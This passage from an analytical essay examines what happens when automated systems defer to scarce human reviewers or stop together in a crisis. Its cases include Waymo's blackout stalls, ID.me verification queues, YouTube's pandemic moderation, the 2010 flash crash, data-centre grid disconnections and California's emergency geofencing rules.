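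City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 PM and 8 PM, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold, so the other 30 averaged less than four minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo vehicles blocked public transport in seven of them, and one of these blockages delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers had little time to deal with these incidents because the blackout had raised the number of 911 calls by about 40%.

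Waymo replied that in over 96% of the stops the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. It added that not all the stops happened at dark signals, since some resulted from congestion, other drivers' behaviour or routine traffic. Both points are reasonable, but the 96% figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted. It would include a vehicle that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away. Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The authority counts at least 63 vehicles that people had to retrieve. It also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles, since only 829 were in the area.

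City records show first responders moving Waymo vehicles in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The records probably undercount the problems, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

The surge in requests does not explain everything that went wrong. The vehicle near the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge began. The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. At the March hearing, however, Waymo blamed the surge for slow replies to vehicles and first responders. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the vehicles. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its vehicles started having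 trouble.

### How a small surge becomes a long queue

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives two of the figures needed to work out how such a queue forms. As of February 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents answer vehicles' requests for help and do not watch them continuously. The rate of these requests is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help.

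The following calculation is therefore an illustration, not a reconstruction of the blackout. It assumes that each request takes an agent one minute and that a vehicle normally asks once an hour. On an ordinary day, 3,000 vehicles would then make 50 requests a minute and keep 50 of the 70 agents busy. Now suppose that a blackout makes 829 of the vehicles ask after every ten minutes of driving:

1. The other 2,171 vehicles still make about 36 requests a minute. If agents answer those first, about 34 agents remain for the 829.
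2. Those 34 agents answer 34 requests a minute.
3. Each vehicle that gets an answer drives for ten minutes before it asks again, so about 340 are driving at any moment.
4. Another 34 are talking to an agent, which leaves 829 − 340 − 34 = 455 waiting.

The average wait is 455 / 34, or about 13 minutes. The queue also forms quickly. If all 829 vehicles are driving when the surge begins, about 275 are waiting after ten minutes and 430 after half an hour. If a manager took an hour to decide what to do, the queue would already be close to its full length.

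The table shows how the number waiting depends on how often the 829 vehicles ask, ignoring random variation.

| Driving time between requests | Waiting, 70 agents | Waiting, 140 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 115 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 285 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 455 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 625 | 205 |

With 70 agents, no queue forms until each vehicle requests help about once every 23 minutes. If requests are more frequent than that, the queue grows fast. A company could go through many small outages without a queue and conclude that its staffing was adequate. Doubling the number of agents to 140 removes the queue when each vehicle requests help every ten minutes, but on an ordinary day 90 of them would have nothing to do.

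The order in which agents answer requests also matters. If they answered all requests in order of arrival, every vehicle would wait about ten minutes. About 395 vehicles would be waiting in the blackout area and another 305 elsewhere, so a power failure in San Francisco would delay taxis in cities that still had power.

The real surge was evidently much milder than the one in the illustration, where vehicles make over 2,000 long stops an hour. Waymo logged 1,593 in eleven hours. The 829 vehicles were probably not all in the area at the same time, and the staffing figures date from two months later.

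When requests have a common cause, a single decision may answer many of them. If 50 vehicles are about to reach the same dead traffic light, an agent could confirm once that it is out of order, leaving each vehicle to judge only the traffic in front of it. Waymo has since added a way to mark a blackout area so that its vehicles need to ask less often. Sharing an answer is much cheaper than employing twice as many agents, but it is safe only if the answer is right for every vehicle that receives it.

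### Deferral rules that take the queue into account

A system could also consider the queue when deciding whether to ask for help. Research on learning to defer, which trains a system to choose which cases to pass to a person, long ignored this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) called capacity a blind spot of the field. If one fraud analyst is better than all the others, the standard methods would send that analyst every case.

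Leitão and colleagues also identified a danger in training the model and the deferral rule together. The model then specialises in the cases it will keep and learns little about those it will pass to human analysts. If the analysts suddenly became unavailable, the model would have to decide those cases itself. The researchers suggest training the model on all cases first and adding the deferral rule afterwards, so that the model could still give a usable answer when nobody is free.

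*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to be right about each case. It then finds the set of assignments with the lowest expected cost that keeps every analyst within a workload limit. The operator sets those limits while the system is in use, so it can adapt if half the team is ill. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. But the operator has to know the limits, and the method does not model cases piling up in a queue.

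Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, do model the queue. Their algorithm decides whether to keep or remove each new post on a social platform, and whether to send it to human reviewers as well. It requests a review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if the algorithm decides alone, ℓ is how many periods the post stays relevant, and Q is the number of similar posts already waiting. The weight β sets how much errors matter compared with delay. Suppose β is 0.05 and ℓ is 500. An ambiguous post with r at 0.4 scores 10, and a clearer one with r at 0.08 scores 2. If five similar posts are waiting in each case, the algorithm sends the ambiguous post to a reviewer and decides the clearer one itself. A rule with a fixed confidence threshold would keep sending both, however long the queue became.

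Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation in which reviewing capacity repeatedly dropped from 9 to 2. Under their settings, reviewers could handle about three-quarters of new posts in normal periods but only a sixth when capacity dropped. The rule's loss stayed close to that of an ideal policy with the same limited reviewers, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse. The rule also compares well in their theoretical analysis. If posts stay relevant four times as long, the extra loss from letting either the algorithm or the reviewers decide everything can grow fourfold, but the upper limit on the rule's extra loss only doubles.

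A second simulation is closer to a crisis because a new kind of post appears when reviewers already have a backlog. Of the new posts, 95% were harmful, but the algorithm did not have this information at first. One version requested reviews only where the immediate benefit seemed to justify the delay. It never sent reviewers any of the new posts, so it never learned that they were harmful. A better version kept one place in the queue for cases it needed to learn from, and it identified the new posts as harmful early on. An operator under pressure might be tempted to cut these learning reviews first, since they help least with current cases.

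Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models. In their tests, a model answers each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. The system either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. It defers if

chance of being right < 1 − M / c

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of deferring one more question, including the delay it causes for later ones. If c is 1 and M is 0.35, the system defers answers with less than a 65% chance of being right. If a longer queue raises M to 0.6, the cut-off falls to 40%. With the costs in their tests, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when nobody is waiting.

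The system has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If its early estimates are too high, it can keep accepting answers without getting the feedback that would correct those estimates. The algorithm guards against this by using a low estimate until it has enough expert answers to justify a higher one.

In the main tests, a question arrived in every round and an expert finished one in 35% of rounds. When experts were slow enough for a queue to form, the algorithm generally did much better than methods that ignored the queue. On medical exam questions, confidence predicted accuracy poorly, and a rule that assumed confidence was accurate had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best version of the algorithm. On mathematics questions, where confidence was more informative, that rule did about as well as the standard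 version of the algorithm.

Neither approach fully covers a surge in requests from many systems at once. Lykouris and Weng allow the number of posts and reviewers to change over time, which covers a sudden rise in volume or a loss of staff. But their algorithm assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type stays the same, so a crisis that made a familiar type of post newly dangerous would mislead it. Saketos and colleagues assume that every round is a random draw from the same conditions, which rules out clusters of hard questions with a common cause and any fall in the model's accuracy. Once the queue is full, their system has to accept the model's answer, even though a crisis might be when that answer is least reliable.

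Both papers also assume that people are always right. But one Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to a federal investigation cited by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Agents rushing through a backlog may well make more such mistakes.

Waiting can also create more work, which these models leave out. In San Francisco, the stopped vehicles added to the congestion, which Waymo gave as one reason for other stops. A queue-aware rule would still have helped if the vehicles had a safe way to act alone, such as parking out of traffic. It would have done little for a vehicle that truly could not tell whether it could cross.

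### Video interviews for unemployment claims

ID.me, a US company that verifies identities online, faced a similar bottleneck during the pandemic. State agencies hired it to check people who claimed unemployment benefits. Its software compared a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and if it could not confirm a match, it sent the claimant to a video call with a staff member. In a letter to Congress, ID.me (2022) described these calls as "human-powered relief valves" and said that 10% to 15% of verifications needed one. The company verified nearly ten million unemployment claimants in two years.

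In an early trial in July 2020, Florida invited about 52,000 people with suspicious claims to verify their identity through ID.me. About 26% tried, and 86% of those succeeded and had their claims processed within 24 hours. ID.me treats this as evidence that the service worked, though the low number who tried could reflect either fraud or honest people who gave up.

By April 2021, average waits for a video call had reached four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked unemployment claims. The average was nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota. These figures come from company data that two House committees published in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022).

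This queue could have formed without any change in how often the software was unsure. If 10,000 claimants use the service each day and 12% need a call, staff handle 1,200 calls. If the number of claimants triples, staff handle 3,600, even though the software defers the same share of cases. A drift detector that monitored only the deferral rate would not have raised an alert. The operator also has to monitor the number of calls and the waiting time.

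Insurance Journal (2022) reported that ID.me regretted the waits but called them "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud". Fraud could well have lengthened the queue, because someone with a false document is likely to fail the automated check and take up staff time. State and federal agencies agreed that fraud was a serious problem. But the committees found no basis for the chief executive's claim that it had cost more than $400 billion, so it is hard to know how much of the waiting was due to fraud.

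The harm from a wait also depends on whether people can do something else in the meantime. ID.me had removed the option to book an appointment because it was "hindering efficiency". Missed appointments might have left some staff idle, but without the option to book, a claimant who relied on a shared library computer could hardly stay in the queue for four hours.

In New Jersey, the average wait was only six minutes. Unlike many other states, New Jersey had also hired another company that checked people's identity in person. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis takes this as evidence for offering an alternative. This is plausible because a second route shortens the queue, but one state is weak evidence, and New Jersey may have differed in other ways.

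### Content moderation without enough moderators

In 2020, YouTube faced the reverse problem when the pandemic kept its reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that its software normally flags potentially harmful videos and sends them to people for review. With reviewers unavailable, the company chose to let the software remove more videos without review rather than leave more harmful videos online.

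| 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

The removals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The other figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, which says only that the earlier number of reinstatements was about a quarter of the later one. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that reinstatements doubled. The two articles may refer to different measures, because the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled while the share of successful appeals doubled, from about a quarter to a half.

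The rise in successful appeals is good evidence that the software removed more videos by mistake, as YouTube had expected. The total number of mistakes is unknown, because people appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Those who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't, so we can't conclude that half of all 11.4 million removals were errors. The figures also don't show how many harmful videos the policy kept offline, which was its purpose.

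YouTube's fallback also changed which cases people reviewed. The company added staff to handle appeals, so reviewers could focus on 325,000 disputed removals instead of checking millions of videos before removal. This uses scarce reviewers efficiently when mistakes can be undone, though a video about a fast-moving emergency may be of little use by the time it is restored. This approach also depends on the affected person noticing the mistake and objecting, as a video's owner can. A patient whose scan a model wrongly cleared would probably not know there was anything to appeal.

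## When many systems stop at once

When a system gets no reply from a person, it often stops as a fallback. This is usually the cautious choice for a single system, because it makes no further mistakes and others can take over its work. When many systems stop together, as the stalled robotaxis did in San Francisco, there may be nobody left to take over.

### How a shared trigger changes the odds

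Suppose 1,000 systems provide a service. Each abstains on 5% of days, and the service fails if more than 10% abstain on the same day. If they abstain independently, an average of 50 abstain each day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9. The service fails if at least 101 abstain, which is more than seven standard deviations above the average and has a chance of about one in 25 billion on any given day. If a single trigger makes all 1,000 abstain together, the service fails on 5% of days, although each system's own record looks the same as it would if they abstained independently.

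The table also covers cases between these extremes by dividing the systems into equal groups, such as the customers of different suppliers. Systems in the same group always abstain together, and each group abstains independently of the others.

| Groups | Systems in each | Days when the service fails | Days when at least half the systems stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 500 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
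| 10 | 100 | 8.6% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 50 | 7.5% | Almost never |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1% | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost never | Almost never |

Having ten suppliers instead of one nearly rules out a total shutdown, but the service fails more often because it fails whenever two suppliers abstain on the same day. A regulator who wanted failures to be rarer as well as smaller would need far more variety than a handful of suppliers could provide.

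The shared influence can also be too weak to notice beforehand. Suppose each system has a 4.9% chance of abstaining on most days, but on one day in 100 an event that affects them all raises it to 15%. The average is still 5%, and the correlation between any two systems is about 0.002. Yet on the day of the event about 150 systems abstain, and the service almost certainly fails.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

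On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, investigated together and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the report's summary.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. At 2:32 PM, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, started passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 PM, the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen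 from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million.

The fall then set off safeguards at other firms. Many ran software that continuously offered to buy and sell shares but paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits. The limits worked as simple novelty detectors, and each pause left the decision to a person.

Staff at these firms had good reasons to be careful. The prices might have come from faulty data. Exchanges might later cancel some of a firm's trades, leaving it with shares it had meant to sell on. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some staff feared there had been a catastrophe that they hadn't yet heard about and that their strategies weren't designed to handle.

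Some firms resumed trading with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but with volume up almost tenfold, they could keep up with only some of their usual securities. Dealers who normally filled many retail customers' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the public exchanges. SEC chairman Schapiro (2011) said a year later, in *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting*, that trading away from the public exchanges normally exceeded 30% of volume but fell to 11% during the worst of the disruption. The firms that stopped therefore also added to the work of those still trading.

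With so few real offers left, some orders to sell "at the market" were matched with stub quotes, token offers at prices nobody expects to trade at. Firms had posted them to meet a formal duty to keep quoting. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, counted 326 securities that fell by more than 60%. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, nearly 70% of them in exchange-traded funds, which rely partly on professional traders to keep their prices in line with the shares the funds hold.

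The damage was brief and concentrated. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 PM changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most securities had returned to sensible prices by about 3:00. In her 2011 speech, Schapiro said the firms' withdrawals were rational for each firm but "extremely disruptive" together.

The pauses explain only part of the crash. The E-Mini had already fallen by more than 5% when the share-trading software paused at about 2:45, so the pauses can't have caused that fall. They explain the penny trades much better, because those came afterwards, while the E-Mini was recovering. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation on the E-Mini's trading records, cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. That answer could refer to programs that kept selling or to programs that stopped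 buying, and the two faults need opposite remedies.

### Data centres that left the grid together

The electricity grid had a similar problem on 10 July 2024, when data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

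1. At about 7 PM, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line.
2. Automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it. Together with the original fault, this caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.
3. Many data centres counted the dips. A typical rule was to switch to backup power after three dips in one minute and stay there until someone switched back by hand.
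4. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

Each data centre was protecting its voltage-sensitive computers and cooling equipment, and the grid's own protection also worked correctly. But grid operators hadn't expected to lose so much demand at once. They traditionally plan for the sudden loss of power stations, which makes frequency fall, whereas a loss of demand makes both frequency and voltage rise. Voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators brought it down, and there was no serious harm.

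A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the regional grid, a mechanical failure took another line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power to protect themselves. This raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW to disconnect. The event was therefore a small cascade, in which one group's protective response triggered another's. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%, slightly less than the two figures combined. PJM rebalanced supply and demand in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the rules allow.

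Data centre operators may not notice that they have contributed to such a problem because, as Power Magazine points out, the strain on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in their own event logs. The logs would record that the backup systems had worked.

The trading software in the flash crash used price limits, and the data centres in the Virginia disconnections used voltage rules, so neither event involved modern AI abstaining. Both are evidence of what happens when many operators adopt similar fallbacks and respond to the same signal, but they don't show how often AI systems would do so.

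AI could make a shared trigger harder to find in advance. NERC learned about the three-dip rule by asking data centre owners, and anyone can work out when it will trigger. A learned uncertainty score follows no such simple rule, so two trading firms that built on the same model might not realise that the same news would raise both systems' uncertainty scores.

### When stopping is the lesser harm

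Whether the systems in these cases should have continued depends on how the damage they would have done compares with the cost of them all stopping. Suppose that in a crisis each of the 1,000 systems would do $100 of damage by continuing and $20 by stopping, and that if they all stopped, the service would fail, costing a further $200,000. Each operator would choose to stop, but if they all did, the total cost would be $220,000, compared with $100,000 if they all continued. If each system would instead do $500 of damage by continuing, continuing would cost $500,000 in total, and it would be better for them all to stop. The two choices cost the same when continuing does $220 of damage per system.

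The case for stopping is therefore strongest when a system in unfamiliar conditions can do a lot of damage. The mutual fund's selling program, for example, had no rule to stop when the price collapsed. The same fund group had earlier combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes in May 2010. Market conditions differed, but a pause in the selling would probably have helped.

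Stopping can also be harmless, or even useful, when everyone stops together. At 2:45:28 PM, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. In testimony for CME, Duffy (2010) said trading reopened at 1,056.75 and the price rose 3.8% to 1,097 in the next three minutes. During the pause nobody could sell into a market without buyers, whereas customers' sell orders kept arriving when individual firms withdrew from the share market.

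The recovery is encouraging, but a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. The pause also didn't prevent the disruption in individual shares, which traded elsewhere. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar brief pauses and uniform price limits across share markets, but it ran the exchange that paused and so had an interest in presenting the pause as a success. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well, but thought five seconds might be too short if there were major news to absorb.

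### Staggered thresholds

In the cost example, the cheapest outcome at $100 of damage per system is for exactly 100 systems to stop, which costs $92,000 and keeps the service running. Giving systems different thresholds may not get close to this, because they can all cross their thresholds at nearly the same time if conditions change quickly.

The voltage dips in Virginia show how little time staggered thresholds can gain. If half the data centres had disconnected after three dips in a minute and the other half after four, the second half would have disconnected only 5.4 seconds later. Setting every threshold at five would have mattered more than staggering them, because no minute contained more than four dips and all the data centres would have stayed connected. The E-Mini fell by 1.7% in its worst 15 seconds. At that speed, it would have crossed thresholds one percentage point apart about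 every nine seconds, too fast for staff at one firm to reassess before the next firm withdrew.

Operators could also change the signal that sets off the fallback. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres when they program equipment to reconnect a faulty line. In the 2024 event, waiting a full minute before the second and third attempts would have meant at most two dips in any minute, too few to trigger the three-dip rule. Waiting delays the line's return to service if an attempt succeeds, but in this case no attempt could have succeeded.

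Staggering could also be unfair, since the systems with the highest thresholds carry the most risk. A trading firm that promised to stay longest in a falling market would expect to lose money and would probably want to be paid for it. Schapiro asked in 2011 whether high-frequency traders should have such obligations, but warned that imposing them on only some firms could be unfair and do little to help the market.

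### Reduced service instead of none

When a system's uncertainty is high, it can often do less instead of stopping. In the flash crash, some firms offered worse prices or traded smaller amounts, which was more useful to a seller than no offer. The summary of the regulators' report doesn't compare the effects of these choices, so we can't tell from it how much they helped.

Exchanges and regulators later proposed a similar compromise for individual shares. Under the plan Schapiro described, a share whose price hit its limit would enter a "limit state" for 15 seconds, giving buyers time to respond. Trading would pause only if the imbalance remained. The plan also lowered the limit from 10% to 5%. The existing rule, a pause after a 10% move in five minutes, would have left at least 98% of the trades and 84% of the securities in the disruption unaffected. Schapiro said the new plan would have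 made "a real difference" on 6 May, but this was a forecast rather than a test result, and her agency's staff had worked on the plan.

Reduced service still has to be useful. Stub quotes technically kept firms in the market but gave customers disastrous prices, and the SEC approved rules to eliminate them in November 2010. Similarly, an unlimited prediction range can meet a coverage target and be useless to a hospital. An AI system that answered every question in a crisis with "consult an expert" could have the same fault.

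For data centres, the equivalent is to ride through a brief dip on batteries and then return to the grid. Many backup systems already do this automatically, so the grid loses the data centres' demand only briefly. Others start a diesel engine and usually need someone to switch them back to the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such large computing loads. The first standards are due by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect requirements to ride through disturbances until 2027.

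### Planned restarts

Systems that stop together can cause a second shock by restarting together. If all 1,260 MW had returned in one step, grid operators would have needed to find that much extra supply immediately. If each data centre had reconnected at a random moment in the next hour, demand would have risen by an average of 21 MW a minute. NERC reports no significant trouble with reconnection in 2024, but recommends that agreements with large users specify how quickly they may reconnect.

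AI systems would need a similar rule for leaving their fallback. A system that restarts whenever its confidence recovers might stop again as soon as others return and change its inputs. Operators could restart a few systems first, check their decisions and wait before restarting more. People would be without the service for longer, so operators would need to decide beforehand which users should get it back first.

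NERC also advises grid companies to calculate how much demand a single fault could remove. For AI, a regulator could first ask operators which supplier and data their systems depend on, what makes the systems stop, and who is allowed to restart them. It could then simulate losing one supplier or receiving one alarming but harmless signal, and count how many systems would stop.

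## Emergency modes declared from outside

Most of the safeguards so far depend on a system, or a monitor attached to it, detecting that conditions have changed. With an emergency mode, people recognize the emergency and declare it. For example, a taxi fleet that is told about a blackout doesn't have to infer it from a series of dark traffic lights.

A declaration can signal concept shift because it contains information that the inputs lack. In the clinic example, a health agency that has compared admissions at many hospitals can announce that the new virus has quadrupled the risk, and the clinic can then prepare 80 beds a week instead of 20. Even without a figure for the increase, the announcement would be useful because the clinic could stop relying on the model and ask doctors to review the 300 patients a week who have both symptoms.

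But someone has to recognise the crisis first, which may take minutes for a fire and weeks for a new disease. The message then has to get through, perhaps while phone lines are busy and the power is out. The operator also needs suitable rules ready. If the clinic's only rule were to double its forecast of 20 patients, it would have 40 beds for 80 patients.

### California's geofencing rules

California has had a system of this kind for driverless vehicles since 1 July 2026, the date that Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives for the start of the emergency provisions. It uses geofences, which are boundaries on a map that the vehicles' software has to respect. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), sets out the procedure:

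1. A police officer, dispatcher or other first responder sends the company a message that identifies an area, for instance by address or coordinates, and gives an initial duration.
2. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. If the emergency lasts longer than expected, the official can extend the period.

Companies must also answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's vehicles on public roads and be able to stop a vehicle, make it move as an official directs, or let the official move it.

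The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the vehicles' departure. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), vehicles already inside the area must exit, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The announcement gives no deadline for the last vehicle to leave, so a company could meet the two-minute limit while one of its vehicles still blocked the street. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department brought its definition of an avoidance area back into line with the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further.

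A city also can't join the scheme in the middle of its first emergency. After an official gives notice that they want to send messages, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary details.

### The messages sent during the blackout

San Francisco was sending "avoid the area" messages before the two-minute rule existed. According to SFMTA, during the December 2025 blackout the city dispatched firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 PM and sent messages to driverless vehicle companies at 5:32 and 5:37. The first fire unit arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo vehicle blocked another unit. Dispatchers phoned Waymo at 5:43, and one dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message.

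Under the present rules, Waymo would have had until about 5:34 to direct its fleet away, two minutes before the first unit arrived. A vehicle that had not yet reached the street might have taken another route. The rule would have helped less if the vehicle was already stopped there, waiting for a remote agent. It is unclear which was the case, or whether Waymo passed the messages on to its fleet.

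For a vehicle that is already stuck, the 30-second phone rule probably matters more. Over about five hours, the city's dispatchers spent 156 minutes on calls to Waymo, most of it on hold. On average, only about half a call was in progress at any moment. Unless other callers were using the line heavily, a few people assigned only to that line could have answered nearly all of the calls promptly. This would cost far less than doubling the number of agents who help vehicles.

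The city had also sent several messages on 8 June 2025, the day of the earlier hotline failure, but Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text. In December the mayor again had to contact Waymo himself. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo project manager accepted full responsibility for that evening's "communication gaps", according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. A channel that works only when the mayor uses it would be of little help in an earthquake that struck several cities.

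Geofencing also suits a single fire better than a citywide blackout. If an official had geofenced the whole area without power, hundreds of vehicles would have had to cross dark junctions to leave it, and many might have sent confirmation requests on the way. Waymo instead told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Reports to the city still peaked after the company suspended its service. Because ordering vehicles to leave can itself cause a surge, it may be better to have them park during a large emergency.

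### The jam of 4 July 2026

Three days after the rules took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. The city had planned a geofence to manage the traffic. Several robotaxis nevertheless stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power, as CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo* describes. Tow trucks could not get through the congestion, and some removals took three to four hours. More than 30 Waymo vehicles got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to a photo caption in KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*

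Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". His letter, covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), asked for a working override and proof that the vehicles can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

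The geofence was a planned traffic measure and the news reports do not mention an emergency message, so the jam did not directly test the two-minute rule. A fireworks show would probably not have justified a message, because the statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence. An early version of the bill, summarised in the California State Assembly's *AB 1777*, would also have allowed messages for construction zones and planned events. But the jam did expose a problem that faster instructions can't fix, which is that a vehicle with an empty battery or boxed in by traffic cannot leave when ordered to.

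Waymo told the state's utilities commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address. The city wanted companies to prepare emergency plans, test them in joint exercises and expand them as their fleets grow. The events of July support the city's position, since an exercise might have revealed the override problem before the crowd arrived. Companies must now also report vehicle immobilisations, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, and those reports could show how often vehicles fail to leave when told to.

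For Fleet Week in October 2026, the city banned robotaxis from a large part of the waterfront during the day but still let ordinary taxis in. Setting a boundary days ahead avoids a rush to leave, but the city can do this only when it knows the date in advance. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that such bans could be a short-term solution in some situations but not a permanent one, because people such as emergency room staff still need to travel.

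The power to clear an area can also be misused. Many people can send a message, and the statute allows any commonly available means of communication. It sets no maximum area or duration, although the official must base the initial duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. A company with two minutes to act has little time to check whether a message is genuine, so a forged one could empty a district of robotaxis and leave passengers without a ride. Agreeing during the 30-day setup on a way to verify senders would reduce that risk without slowing real messages.

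### Waymo's alert and blackout marking

After the blackout, Waymo made two changes. It told the commission that an internal alert now goes off when requests for help with dark traffic lights rise suddenly. This alert is a drift detector that pools requests from many vehicles. The company can also declare to its fleet that a region is blacked out, which gives vehicles there more context and reduces the number of requests they make.

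Pooling should make the alert quick. Suppose the fleet normally makes two such requests every ten minutes, and the alert goes off when a ten-minute block contains at least ten. If requests are independent, chance alone would set it off about once every five months. A blackout that raised the rate to 100 every ten minutes would set it off in about one minute.

A vehicle's cameras can show that one traffic light is dark, but not whether a single signal has failed or a third of the city has lost power. Marking the region supplies that information. In the earlier illustration, where 829 vehicles each requested help after every ten minutes of driving, the queue would disappear if the marking cut requests by a little over half.

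The choice of signal still limits how early the alert can come. In December, the alert could have saved much of the hour between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, but vehicles had been detecting dark traffic lights since noon. Counting those lights, or taking outage reports from the electricity company, would probably have given an earlier warning.

Marking a region also makes many vehicles less cautious at once. If someone draws the boundary too widely or forgets to remove it when the power returns, every vehicle inside relies on the same mistaken context. The company also saves staff time when vehicles send fewer requests, so it has some incentive to mark regions generously. Waymo's filing gives no results from a later blackout, and the fireworks jam did not test this feature because it involved congestion and dead batteries, not dark signals.

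### Market-wide trading halts

US stock markets have an emergency mode that no official has to declare. All exchanges stop trading together if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls far enough below its previous close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 PM | From 3:25 PM |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

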